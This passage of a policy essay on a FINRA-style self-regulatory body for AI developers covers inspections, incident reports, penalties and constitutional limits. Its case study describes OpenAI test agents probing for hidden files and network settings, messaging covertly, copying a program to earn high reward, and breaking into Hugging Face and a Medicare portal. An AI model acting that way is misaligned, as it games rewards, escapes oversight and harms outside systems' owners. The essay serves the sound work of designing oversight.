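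A test result also goes out of date when the developer changes the model or gives it new tools. The Council on Foreign Relations therefore recommends certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a model at a single point in time.

Testing can itself cause harm, as it did at Hugging Face. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models broke into real systems during tests. A self-regulatory body that ran such tests could have the same kind of accident, so someone would need to inspect its laboratories too.

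### Inspecting training and internal use

Besides pre-deployment tests, Thomas proposes that inspectors audit how a company selects data, trains models and monitors them after release. Inspectors would need training logs, records of which behaviour was rewarded, network logs and transcripts of agents' reasoning.

OpenAI's investigation shows how much such records can reveal. During one of the training runs that produced the model that led the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and sent one another unauthorised messages. One agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward for it. OpenAI had these records all along but measured the trends only after the attack, using monitoring software it had improved with lessons from the attack. Outside inspectors with the same records might also have missed the pattern unless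 they had looked for it.

Companies can also leave things off the list, as Madoff did with his third floor. To guard against this, an AI body could follow the advice of FINRA's reviewers and compare a developer's list of training runs with its cloud bills, chip purchases and electricity use. This would work best for developers that rent their computers, because a developer with its own data centres would supply many of the records used to check its list.

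AI has no counterpart to a stock exchange that could supply independent data for constant surveillance. The closest substitute would be a live feed of a company's security alerts to the body. This would help only if the company had set its alerts to catch the right behaviour and the body had enough staff to read them.

### Incident reports

Incident reporting needs the least access, so even a registry can run it. New York's 72-hour deadline is far shorter than FINRA's 30 days, and AI incidents move quickly enough to justify it. Software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), drawing on a talk by OpenAI at a security conference, reports that the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of servers in under 13 hours.

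A company can report only what it has noticed and understood, and it might record the start of a serious incident as an ordinary technical fault. A useful rule would require a short preliminary report when staff suspect unauthorised activity, even if they cannot yet explain it, and would let the company correct the report later without penalty. The rule would need to define a suspicious event fairly precisely, or the body would receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook the serious ones.

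### Evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit in September 2026 could follow a project as it develops and ask the engineers about anything odd. To do this well, they need access to internal systems and messages, the right to report to the self-regulatory body without the company's permission, and protection from dismissal by the company. They may come to like their colleagues and hesitate to embarrass them, so the body should pay the evaluators and move them between companies. A handful of people would still need good software to keep track of thousands of AI agents.

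Outside auditors, such as those that companies must hire under the White House Accord, are more independent but see less. They need records, interviews and a say over what they examine. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. They produced 91 pages, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period left out the warning signs of May and June and most of the later break-in at OpenAI itself. A self-regulatory body that commissioned the audit could set the dates.

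FINRA checked that Madoff's auditor had a licence and was a separate company. The SEC later alleged that the auditor depended on Madoff financially and had never carried out a meaningful audit. A register of auditors, such as California's, can show that an auditor is licensed and separate from the company it audits, but someone has to inspect the auditor's work to find out whether its audits are meaningful.

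Whistleblowers already have access to the evidence, but they need a confidential channel, legal protection and a recipient who understands what they report. FINRA opened a whistleblower office in March 2009, and by September its tips had led to twelve referrals to the SEC. At an AI company, perhaps five people know about a particular experiment, so management can easily guess who reported it. Thomas suggests a more routine channel. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who would form a committee with officers from other companies and could warn the SRO's board directly. The developers would still pay these officers, so the body should also accept anonymous tips from other employees.

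### The attack on Hugging Face

An OpenAI model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the attack, so pre-deployment tests that covered only public releases would have missed it.

The table compares what two hypothetical bodies could have learned. Both have a 72-hour reporting rule like New York's. The enforcement body also has evaluators inside OpenAI, access to its logs and alerts, and a power like the one Rule 8210 grants.

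| Date in 2026 | Event | Registration body | Enforcement body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing | Could learn of it from an evaluator or the logs and ask who else knew |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the message board and let the test continue | Probably nothing | Could see the alert and demand the reasons for continuing |
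| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | Perhaps a brief report by 8 July | The same report, plus the logs behind it |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face passwords and access keys online and break into its servers | Nothing | Could see the activity in OpenAI's network logs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents | The public announcement | Could order every member to check whether the agents were its own |
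| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its agents and discloses it | A report from OpenAI | The report, full records and testimony under oath |

The alert of 27 June was the best opportunity, because it came almost two weeks before the agents turned to Hugging Face. By 5 July much less time was left. OpenAI fixed the security holes it knew about and resumed testing, but the managers in charge did not know about the message board. A report from them might have described an outage and some compromised passwords, which alone would have given inspectors little reason to worry. Inspectors might have understood the danger if they had also asked for the logs and spoken to the team that had seen the board in May, although the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

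A regulator would have had another chance to find out when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI asked that day whether the attack had affected it, but did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A body with a dozen members could have asked all of them on 16 July to search their logs for connections to Hugging Face. This would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but OpenAI's agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, and a search might have stopped them sooner.

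After OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, the registration body could have asked for more information and waited. The enforcement body could have demanded the records on the first day and, while memories were fresh, questioned the staff who let the test continue. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure. Axios reported that the attorney general of Alabama served OpenAI with a subpoena that week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

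### The Medicare portal

On 18 June OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and reported it to Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access.

A registration body could have shortened only the second delay. Even if OpenAI learned of the access on the last day of August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 3 September, a week before Australia heard. Under a 30-day deadline like FINRA's, OpenAI would have been on time if it learned of the access on or after 11 August. Either deadline would have applied only if the rule required developers to report unauthorised access to a government website even without evidence of damage.

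An enforcement body might have shortened the first delay. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, the body could have demanded a list of every outside system OpenAI's agents had contacted since May, and the network logs needed to check it. If OpenAI had kept those logs, a thorough search could have revealed the Medicare access before August. Inspectors who asked only about Hugging Face would have missed it, just as FINRA's inspectors missed Madoff's fraud while they checked his capital.

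Neither body would have helped Australia if it kept the report to itself. A confidential report to an American regulator does not warn a foreign agency that it may need to secure its systems. An AI body would need a duty to make sure that victims find out promptly, wherever they are, and a way for victims to complain to the body directly.

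## Penalties and the process for imposing them

FINRA can respond to a violation with anything from a private letter to expulsion. A firm that contests a formal penalty can take its case to a hearing panel, an internal appeals council, the SEC and finally a federal court. These stages protect firms against mistakes and bias, but a case that goes through all of them can take far longer than an AI model stays on the market.

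### From investigation to hearing

Most of FINRA's enforcement cases start when the staff who inspect firms or watch the markets refer a suspected violation to the enforcement department. Under the procedures in FINRA's *Enhancing Enforcement* (2026), enforcement staff offer the firm a meeting at the start to explain their concerns, then update the firm at least every 90 days. Once they have the facts, they offer to review their findings and evidence with the firm. If they still intend to bring charges, they send a Wells notice describing the charges, and the firm normally has 30 days to reply in writing.

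Many investigations end without a formal penalty. Staff may drop the matter or send a cautionary action letter, which is an informal warning. A firm that accepts a formal penalty can settle by signing a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent, and so gives up its right to a hearing and an appeal.

In 2025 FINRA asked a law professor and a former SEC commissioner to review its enforcement. Their report, *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (Eckert and Paredes, 2026), advises FINRA to consider alternatives to formal charges when these would fix a problem or compensate investors sooner. The advice rests on interviews and the reviewers' own judgement, not an analysis of past cases, so the report cannot show whether firms behave better after lenient treatment. The advice suits AI in one respect, because a developer can often repair a model's safeguards long before an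 enforcement case could be finished.

If the firm does not settle, enforcement staff file a complaint with FINRA's Office of Hearing Officers. According to FINRA's *Guide to the Disciplinary Hearing Process*, a hearing officer employed by FINRA chairs a three-person panel whose other two members come mainly from the securities industry. Only FINRA's chief executive can dismiss a hearing officer, and the officer can appeal the dismissal to a committee of the board. The panel consults published sanction guidelines and explains its ruling in writing, according to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*.

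An AI body with about a dozen members could not easily copy this panel, because almost anyone with recent experience at a frontier developer would have worked for the accused company or a rival. The body would probably need to recruit academics, retired engineers or specialists from government laboratories.

### A case that lasted more than ten years

Frank Black had worked in the securities industry since 1971 and founded the brokerage Southeast Investments in 1997. FINRA charged him and the firm in September 2015. In its final decision, FINRA (2025) lists three charges: that they had fabricated documents and falsely testified that Black had inspected four representatives' offices, that they had no reasonable system for keeping and reviewing business emails, and that they had failed to keep some of those emails.

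The four representatives testified at a hearing in 2016, and the panel believed them. It imposed $243,000 in fines and barred Black from the industry for life, according to *Frank Black v. SEC* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, 2026). Black and the firm appealed to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which reviews the panels' decisions. An appeal normally suspends the penalty until the council rules. In May 2019 the council upheld the bar but cut the fines to $146,000.

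The next appeal went to the SEC, which can affirm, change or set aside FINRA's penalties. An appeal to the SEC does not automatically suspend a penalty, and Black's bar stayed in force for the four and a half years the SEC took to decide. In December 2023 the SEC upheld the findings about the emails and $73,500 of the fines. It set aside the findings of fabrication and false testimony, along with the bar, because FINRA had handed over notes and a memorandum too late and needed to consider a claim that someone had destroyed evidence.

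The SEC sent those charges back to FINRA and suggested a new cross-examination of the four witnesses. The SEC's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss and Reissuing Previous Opinion and Order* (2026) recounts that by June 2025 FINRA could compel only one of them to testify, and that it dropped the charges partly for that reason. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had refused to hear Black's challenge to the SEC's decision because part of the case was still open. The SEC reissued its decision in January 2026 so that the court could review it. In March a lower court dismissed Black's separate suit against FINRA's structure. By then, ten and a half years after the complaint, the Fourth Circuit had not ruled on the fines.

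The outcome is bad whether or not Black was guilty. If he was innocent, he lost four and a half years of his career to a charge that FINRA later abandoned. If he fabricated the documents, he escaped punishment for the most serious of the three violations.

Much of the delay came from the SEC, which supervises FINRA. FINRA charged Black, held the hearing and decided the internal appeal in less than four years, but the SEC took longer than that to review the result. A court of appeals adds another stage but rarely reopens the facts. In a case about a man who had ignored FINRA's requests for information, the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington, treated the SEC's findings as conclusive because substantial evidence supported them.

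Thomas proposes the same sequence for AI, with appeals to the SRO's board, the supervisor and a federal court. He expects appeals to be rare, because a disputed finding would first go through a settlement process designed to fix the problem. That may be optimistic when billions of dollars depend on a release. The Cato Institute suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for the supervisor's review and decide in advance whether a developer may keep a model on the market, with temporary safeguards, during an appeal. Without such rules, a developer could delay a penalty until the model was obsolete.

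### What FINRA imposes

FINRA can fine a firm or individual, order restitution to customers and take away profits from a violation (disgorgement). It can also suspend individuals and firms, bar individuals permanently and expel firms. The table shows the totals FINRA published for 2020 to 2024 and those in its 2025 annual report.

| Year | Fines and disgorgement | Restitution | People suspended | People barred | Firms suspended | Firms expelled |
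|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $60.7 million | $25.2 million | 375 | 246 | 2 | 2 |
| 2021 | $97.9 million | $47.0 million | 386 | 269 | 3 | 1 |
| 2022 | $64.4 million | $26.2 million | 328 | 227 | 3 | 7 |
| 2023 | $103.2 million | $7.5 million | 257 | 178 | 4 | 5 |
| 2024 | $75.6 million | $24.0 million | 354 | 182 | 4 | 4 |
| 2025 | $77.6 million | $17.1 million | 235 | 187 | 4 | 1 |

In these six years FINRA expelled 20 firms and barred 1,289 people, or about 64 people for every firm. Expulsion is rare even though the industry has about 3,200 firms and customers of an expelled firm can usually move their accounts to another one.

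Most FINRA fines are small. It imposed only ten fines of $1 million or more in 2025, including two of $5 million or more, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. A single $26 million penalty against two Robinhood companies made up about a third of the year's total. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* cites a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland showing that disciplinary actions fell 22 per cent that year. Fewer cases could mean that firms behaved better or that FINRA pursued them less, and the totals don't show which.

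InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports complaints from executives of small brokerages that FINRA targets firms without the resources or influence to fight back. A self-regulatory body for AI developers would have few such members. Most could afford to contest every penalty through every stage, so FINRA's record with small brokers is a poor guide to how an AI body would fare.

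### Penalties without enforcement powers

A registration body can pass evidence of a violation to a body with the power to punish it. The MSRB, for example, relies on FINRA, the SEC and the banking agencies to punish violations of its rules. A referral is useful only if the recipient has the staff and the will to follow it up. FINRA's predecessor did little with the SEC's warning about Allen Stanford.

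The body may also be able to strike a firm off its register. That ends the firm's business if the law bars unregistered firms from operating, as California's law will for AI auditors. Otherwise the firm loses only its public listing. Striking off is also a crude penalty when the body cannot fine or suspend firms, because it must then choose between the harshest penalty and none.

An unsupervised body such as SAFA could expel a member. The company would lose some reputation and access to whatever the members share, but it would keep its models, its customers and its right to sell. Members could agree by contract to pay fines, as clubs in a sports league do, but a developer facing a large fine could resign.

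Reputation could still matter if customers acted on it. A bank might refuse to buy from an expelled developer, or an insurer might charge it higher premiums. SAFA's founders could encourage this by publishing the reasons for an expulsion, so that customers could tell a serious safety failure from a dispute over fees.

### How large a fine must be

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the expected fine is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. If *p* is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the violation, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain, the condition is:

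*p × F > G*, or *F > G ÷ p*

A developer with annual revenue of $60 billion takes in about $4.93 billion every 30 days. If it skips a compulsory 30-day review and the early release adds 10 per cent to revenue over that period, it gains about $493 million. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, the fine must exceed about $616 million to make the violation unprofitable on average.

All these figures are illustrative. The calculation assumes that revenue arrives evenly through the year, that the extra revenue costs nothing to earn, that detection always leads to punishment, and that the early release brings no benefit after the 30 days. The table varies the assumptions.

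| Extra revenue during the 30 days | Share kept as profit | Gain | Chance of detection | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | $493 million | 80% | $616 million |
| 10% | Half | $247 million | 80% | $308 million |
| 10% | All | $493 million | 50% | $986 million |
| 10% | All | $493 million | 20% | $2.47 billion |
| 20% | All | $986 million | 80% | $1.23 billion |
| 20% | All | $986 million | 50% | $1.97 billion |

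The chance of detection matters most, and it varies greatly between violations. A body that requires a review before every public release would notice a missing one almost at once, so 80 per cent may be too low an estimate of the chance of detection in that case. If a company used a model only for its own research, outsiders might never find out. The company's gain would also be harder to value, because it would come from faster progress rather than immediate sales.

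Detection also does not guarantee punishment, as the Black case shows. If the body had an 80 per cent chance of noticing the violation and its penalty had a 70 per cent chance of surviving the appeals, the chance of punishment would be 56 per cent and the fine would have to exceed $881 million. Delay weakens a fine further. For a company that expects a return of 10 per cent a year on its money, a $616 million fine due in five years without interest is equivalent to paying about $383 million today, which is less than the gain.

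A regulator needs a smaller fine if it also takes back the profit. If the developer had to surrender the $493 million whenever the body caught it, an additional fine of $123 million would be enough, since the company would still lose $616 million in total. The body would have to estimate how much of the month's revenue came from the early release, and the company's accountants would know far more about that than it would.

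A fine of $616 million would be about 24 times FINRA's fine against Robinhood and more than eight times the total of all fines FINRA imposed in 2025. It would also be about three times the $200 million annual budget of the testing body in the earlier example.

The calculation leaves out the harm that the review is meant to prevent, which could far exceed the developer's gain. A fine also fails to deter a company that expects to go bankrupt unless it releases first, because it may not survive to pay.

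### The fines that existing laws allow

California's SB 53, which has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since the start of 2026, allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

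None of these laws itself requires a 30-day review. A large developer could still break the California or New York law by skipping a review it had promised in its own framework, because both require large developers to follow what they publish.

| Law | Maximum for the developer in the example | Would the maximum exceed $616 million? | Chance of punishment needed for the maximum to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
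| California's SB 53 | $1 million for one violation | No | Cannot deter |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation | No | Cannot deter |
| EU AI Act | $1.8 billion, if the previous year's turnover was also $60 billion | Yes | More than 27% |

Even if a court counted each of the 30 days as a separate violation, the maximum would be $30 million in California and $88 million in New York. The developer in the example would earn more than $88 million from the early release in less than six days. The fines are trivial as a price for breaking the rule, but they may still influence a company that fears a public lawsuit by a state attorney general or worries about how the violation would look to a jury in a later case.

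The European limit works better because it grows with the company. In the example, the fine needed to deter a developer that gains 10 per cent from an early release is about 1 per cent of its annual revenue, whatever its size. But the limit is based on the previous year's turnover, which is a problem in such a fast-growing industry. A developer with $60 billion in revenue this year and $20 billion last year would face a maximum fine of $600 million, slightly less than the amount needed to deter it.

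A regulator may also impose less than the maximum fine. The European Commission must set a fine in proportion to the violation and would probably reserve anything near 3 per cent for a grave or repeated offence. A developer that expected to be fined a tenth of the maximum would weigh a possible fine of $180 million against its $493 million gain and release the model.

### Why expulsion is hard to believe

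Expulsion from a compulsory body would cost a developer far more than any of these fines, so it looks like the strongest deterrent. Suppose expulsion cost the developer in the example a full year's revenue, and the chance of detection were 80 per cent. The expected loss would exceed the $493 million gain if the chance of expulsion after detection were slightly more than 1 per cent.

A developer might well think it unlikely that the government supervisor would cut off access to its models over a single missed review, because the hospitals, banks and government agencies that had built those models into their software would all lose them at once. Replacing a model means testing the new one on every task the old one performed, and the remaining developers might not have enough computing power to serve everyone who needed to switch. Customers would complain to the supervisor and to Congress, and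 some of the agencies affected would belong to the same government as the supervisor.

Expelling the largest member in the earlier five-member example would also cost the body 40 per cent of its fees. The other members would gain the expelled company's customers, so a court would have reason to suspect their motives. Courts have already limited how quickly FINRA can expel a firm. Thomas acknowledges that each of the dozen or so members would have outsized political and cultural influence. He reserves a ban on operating for extreme cases.

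Expulsion might not make the public safer, because an expelled company would still have its models, computers and staff. It could sell abroad or publish its model weights, and the body's inspectors would no longer have a right to visit it.

The threat of expulsion is more believable after a disaster, when voters might demand that the government close the company even if that harmed its customers. But before the disaster, a regulator that could only threaten expulsion would have no convincing response to smaller violations.

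The threat of a penalty is more credible when the penalty targets one model for a limited time. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days, which suggests that the government will carry out such a threat.

### Smaller steps

In a July article, Thomas splits penalties between the SRO and its supervisor. The SRO would impose lighter ones, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. The supervisor would handle major violations that call for a large fine or the suspension of a model already in use. In April he had proposed letting the SRO itself fine developers and suspend their models. The later version is more realistic, because a developer would find it harder to defy a government agency than a body that depends partly on the developer's cooperation.

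#### Extra tests and closer monitoring

Extra tests can be expensive for a developer because they delay its next release. In the example, each day of early release was worth about $16 million. If the developer's next model would bring a similar increase in revenue, the body could cancel the expected gain from the skipped review by adding 37.5 days of testing before that model's release. Customers would keep the products they already used, so this threat is much more credible than expulsion. If the skipped review had let a dangerous model onto the market, the body would also have to test that model immediately, because delaying the next one would not make it safer.

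Closer monitoring costs the developer less money and gives the body more information. The body could place an additional evaluator in the company or require weekly reports on how staff use a model internally. Either measure raises the chance of detecting the next violation, so a smaller fine can deter it. If the chance rose from 50 to 80 per cent, the fine needed in the example would fall from $986 million to $616 million.

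#### Limits on one model and temporary suspension

If only some uses of a model are dangerous, the body could restrict just those. It could require the developer to block advanced hacking tasks, or to check customers' identities before giving them access. OpenAI voluntarily placed limits of this kind on the release of GPT-5.6. Users can find ways around such limits, so inspectors would have to test them as well as the model. For models with minor deficiencies, the Cato Institute suggests provisional certification with a deadline for fixing the problems.

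Suspension withdraws the whole model for a set period. In the example, the body can choose the length without knowing how much the developer earned. If customers return to the old model during the suspension, each suspended day costs the developer about as much as it earned from each day of early release. To deter developers from skipping review, the suspension therefore has to last longer than the length of the review divided by the chance of detection. For a 30-day review, that is more than 37.5 days if the chance of detection is 80 per cent, 60 days at 50 per cent and 150 days at 20 per cent.

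This only works if the older model is still available and customers can easily switch back. After several months they might have built products that need the new model, and a long suspension would then punish them along with the developer. A quick decision is therefore more useful than a long suspension. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have already downloaded it.

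A published scale of penalties would make these steps more effective. FINRA's sanction guidelines give its panels a common starting point. An AI body could state in advance that a member's first missed review leads to extra tests on its next model, a second to a suspension, and a third to a referral to the supervisor with a recommendation for a large fine. The body would then find it harder to excuse a powerful member, because everyone could see that it had departed from its own scale.

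#### Licences for safety officers

Thomas would let the SRO require the safety officers who approve evaluations at each developer to hold a licence. An officer who approved a false or incomplete evaluation could lose the licence, and with it the right to approve evaluations at any member company. Officers could keep their licences when they changed employers, and a professional body outside the company would recognise their work.

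The threat to revoke an officer's licence is credible because the company can replace the officer without interrupting service to its customers. This is probably one reason why FINRA's bars on individuals far outnumber its expulsions of firms. A licence also helps an officer resist a manager who wants a quick approval. The officer can refuse because signing might end their career, and an unlicensed colleague cannot sign instead.

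But the manager might overrule the officer, or withhold the evidence that would have led to a refusal. If only officers held licences, the company could blame one of them and leave the person who made the decision in place. The rules would therefore have to cover senior executives too, as FINRA's already cover people who control a brokerage without being registered themselves. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* reports that Eric Smith argued that a private body could not discipline someone who had never joined it. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected this argument because he controlled a member firm. It left in place his ban from the industry and an order to pay $130,000 in restitution, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Sanctions Upheld Against Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026).

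Personal penalties also need a faster appeals process than the one Black went through. An engineer who won an appeal after four and a half years away from frontier AI would return to a field that had changed greatly. If qualified people thought an honest mistake could keep them out of the field for that long, they might refuse to become safety officers, and developers would have to appoint less capable people.

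#### Government contracts

Thomas suggests that the executive branch could buy AI only from developers that comply with SRO standards approved by CAISI. This would not need a new statute, so a voluntary body could have a real penalty before Congress acts. If federal agencies accounted for 2 per cent of the example developer's revenue, losing their business for a year would cut its sales by $1.2 billion. The lost profit would be smaller, and a developer with no federal customers would lose nothing.

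Ending a developer's government contracts would also harm the government. An agency that relied on the developer's models for cyber defence or intelligence work would ask for an exemption, and the developer would know this. The government could avoid most of this problem by continuing its existing contracts and refusing new ones until the developer had completed the missing review. Agencies could then keep using the systems they depend on, while the developer would lose new orders to its rivals.

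## Government supervision and its constitutional limits

A law that required AI developers to join a self-regulatory body would give that body's rules and penalties the force of government. The US Constitution lets a private body hold such power only if a public agency controls its use. Courts agree on most of what this means for writing rules, but they disagree about how closely an agency must control enforcement. A case about horse racing may settle that question.

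### How a private rule becomes binding

FINRA cannot put an ordinary new rule into force by itself. Under section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act, it files the text and its reasons with the SEC, which publishes the proposal for public comment. The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with the Act. It has 45 days from publication to approve the rule, reject it or open a fuller review, and it can extend this period to 90 days. The fuller review can last until 240 days after publication. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved.

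Minor rule changes take effect sooner. A change in members' fees, an interpretation of an existing rule or a purely administrative change can take effect as soon as FINRA files it. Other uncontroversial changes normally take effect after 30 days. The SEC has 60 days from filing to suspend any of these changes and put them through the full procedure.

An AI body would need one track for maintenance, such as replacing leaked test questions, and another with public comment for policy, such as deciding how much help with a biological weapon is too much. But the SEC's longest timetable would be too slow for AI. A compulsory test for a new model's unexpected ability could take effect almost eight months after the body proposed it, and the developer might have released another model by then.

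In 2020, Congress set a shorter time limit for reviewing proposals from the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), a private non-profit corporation that writes national rules on doping and racetrack safety. HISA sends its proposals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which publishes them for comment. According to *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026), the FTC must decide within 60 days of publication.

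### Ordering a rule or rewriting one

The power to approve rules lets a supervisor block bad rules, but not require an SRO to write rules that are missing. Thomas warns that an SRO without outside pressure would serve its own interests best by writing one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stopping.

The SEC can deal with this problem itself because it may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any SRO it supervises, though it rarely does so. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), can order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter and can send back a standard it dislikes. But FERC cannot write the standard, and Thomas says it cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. FERC could keep rejecting weak drafts while the grid went without the protection FERC had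 asked for.

Thomas would let the AI supervisor ask the SRO for a rule on a particular topic by a statutory deadline and impose its own rule if the response was inadequate. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the supervisor could have given the SRO two months to propose limits on agents' internet access during tests. Developers would have a good reason to respond properly, since they would rather draft the rule than receive one from the government. The threat of an imposed rule would work only if the supervisor employed people who could write a competent rule about AI agents.

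### The private nondelegation doctrine

The constitutional rule behind these procedures is the private nondelegation doctrine. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces the doctrine's outline to two Supreme Court cases about coal.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that bound smaller coal producers to the minimum wages and maximum hours that their largest competitors had negotiated with mine workers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form." In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld the amended law, under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

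An AI statute that let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write compulsory tests for a start-up without government supervision would have the same flaw as the statute struck down in *Carter Coal*. The companies could lawfully draft the same tests for an agency to approve.

The agency does not have to reject its advisers' recommendations often. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a fund to which telecommunications companies must contribute. A private corporation estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenue, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the rate. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the corporation's work. The Court replied that the recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

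That ruling helps Thomas's levy on computing, because the SRO would propose a budget and the supervisor would approve it. It would also protect a small supervisor that accepted most of the SRO engineers' drafts. But a supervisor that approved everything would satisfy the Court without protecting the public, so the constitutional test is a poor measure of good supervision.

The parts of the securities procedure that work without the SEC's approval look more vulnerable to constitutional challenge after *Consumers' Research*. The SEC can suspend a fee change that took effect on filing, but no government official approved it first. Nor does any official approve a rule that passes because the SEC missed a deadline. An AI statute could easily avoid this problem by requiring an official to approve even minor changes within a few days.

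### What the horse racing cases settled about rules

When Congress created HISA, it copied much of the securities system but left out the supervisor's power to rewrite rules. The FTC could check only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the statute. When people objected to HISA's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it lacked the power to question HISA's views. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in 2022 because of these limits on the FTC's power.

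Congress amended the law within weeks to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" HISA's rules, using wording from securities law. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have since accepted HISA's rule-writing. The challengers pointed out that a HISA rule can stay in force while the FTC goes through the slower process of changing it. Judge Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit, answered that the FTC could postpone a new rule's effective date.

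This history limits how far an AI statute can shield an SRO from its supervisor. Thomas fears a politicised supervisor taking over the drafting, so he would confine its edits to subjects listed in the statute. He would also require public comment on its requests, reasons for its decisions and court review. Limiting the subjects is probably constitutional, but barring the supervisor from changing a rule solely over a policy disagreement with the SRO would repeat the defect of the first horse racing law.

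It is less clear that the supervisor must be able to edit rules. Thomas says some courts have suggested that it must. But the FTC's original problem was that it could not reject a rule for being unwise, and FERC supervises NERC without the power to write its standards. Congress would still be safer giving an AI supervisor the power to edit, which the supervisor needs anyway to fill gaps.

### Where the courts disagree about enforcement

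HISA can investigate people in racing, issue subpoenas, impose fines and ask a court to stop violations. It contracts with another private organization to enforce its doping rules, and that organization's decisions count as HISA's own. Anyone HISA punishes can appeal to a judge at the FTC and then to the commissioners, who can consider the case afresh and hear new evidence. The penalty normally takes effect at once unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

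The Sixth Circuit found this sufficient in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that HISA "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement", as Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reports. The court also noted that the FTC could use its power over rules to require HISA to seek permission before any enforcement action.

That victory came partly from how the challengers had brought the case. They attacked the whole law instead of a particular penalty, so they had to show that no use of it could be valid. The Justice Department's lawyers need only one lawful example to defeat such a challenge. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, give the example of a jockey who hits a horse too often with a riding crop. HISA watches the video and imposes a penalty. The FTC then watches the same video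 and decides for itself, so in practice, they argue, HISA has only made a recommendation.

The example is well chosen because the video contains all the evidence. In an investigation of an AI developer, by contrast, inspectors would decide which of thousands of training runs to examine and whom to question, so a supervisor reviewing the case later would see mostly what the inspectors had chosen to collect.

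The Fifth Circuit rejected HISA's enforcement powers in June 2026. It treated investigating, searching, punishing and suing as executive work, and found that the FTC could not overrule HISA's decisions to investigate or charge someone. The court considered review at the end too late, partly because a person under investigation might settle before the FTC had looked at the case.

A firm that settles with FINRA gives up its right to appeal, and Thomas wants most AI disputes to end in an agreement to fix the problem. The supervisor might then see only the few cases in which a developer refused to settle. A statute could require the self-regulatory body to send every proposed settlement to the supervisor, which would have two weeks to object. This would also help the public by making it harder to hide an overly generous deal with a powerful member.

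Two days after the Sixth Circuit's ruling, the FTC approved a rule requiring HISA to get the FTC's permission before issuing a subpoena or filing a suit. According to Sauer and colleagues, HISA has never taken either step. Six months later, the Fifth Circuit still ruled against HISA's enforcement powers, noting that the statute itself does not require HISA to get this permission.

#### Where the litigation stands

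The Supreme Court has intervened twice. In October 2024 it suspended the Fifth Circuit's earlier ruling against HISA's enforcement powers, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association*. In June 2025 it told the appeals courts to reconsider their rulings in light of *Consumers' Research*, which led to the present conflict.

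Oklahoma and its allies asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review their defeat in the Sixth Circuit. In August, HISA and the federal government each petitioned for review of the Fifth Circuit's ruling. The government wants the Court to hear the August petitions and put Oklahoma's on hold. All three petitions were pending on 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Court often agrees to hear a case when a lower court has struck down a federal statute and other courts disagree, so a decision in 2027 is likely but not certain.

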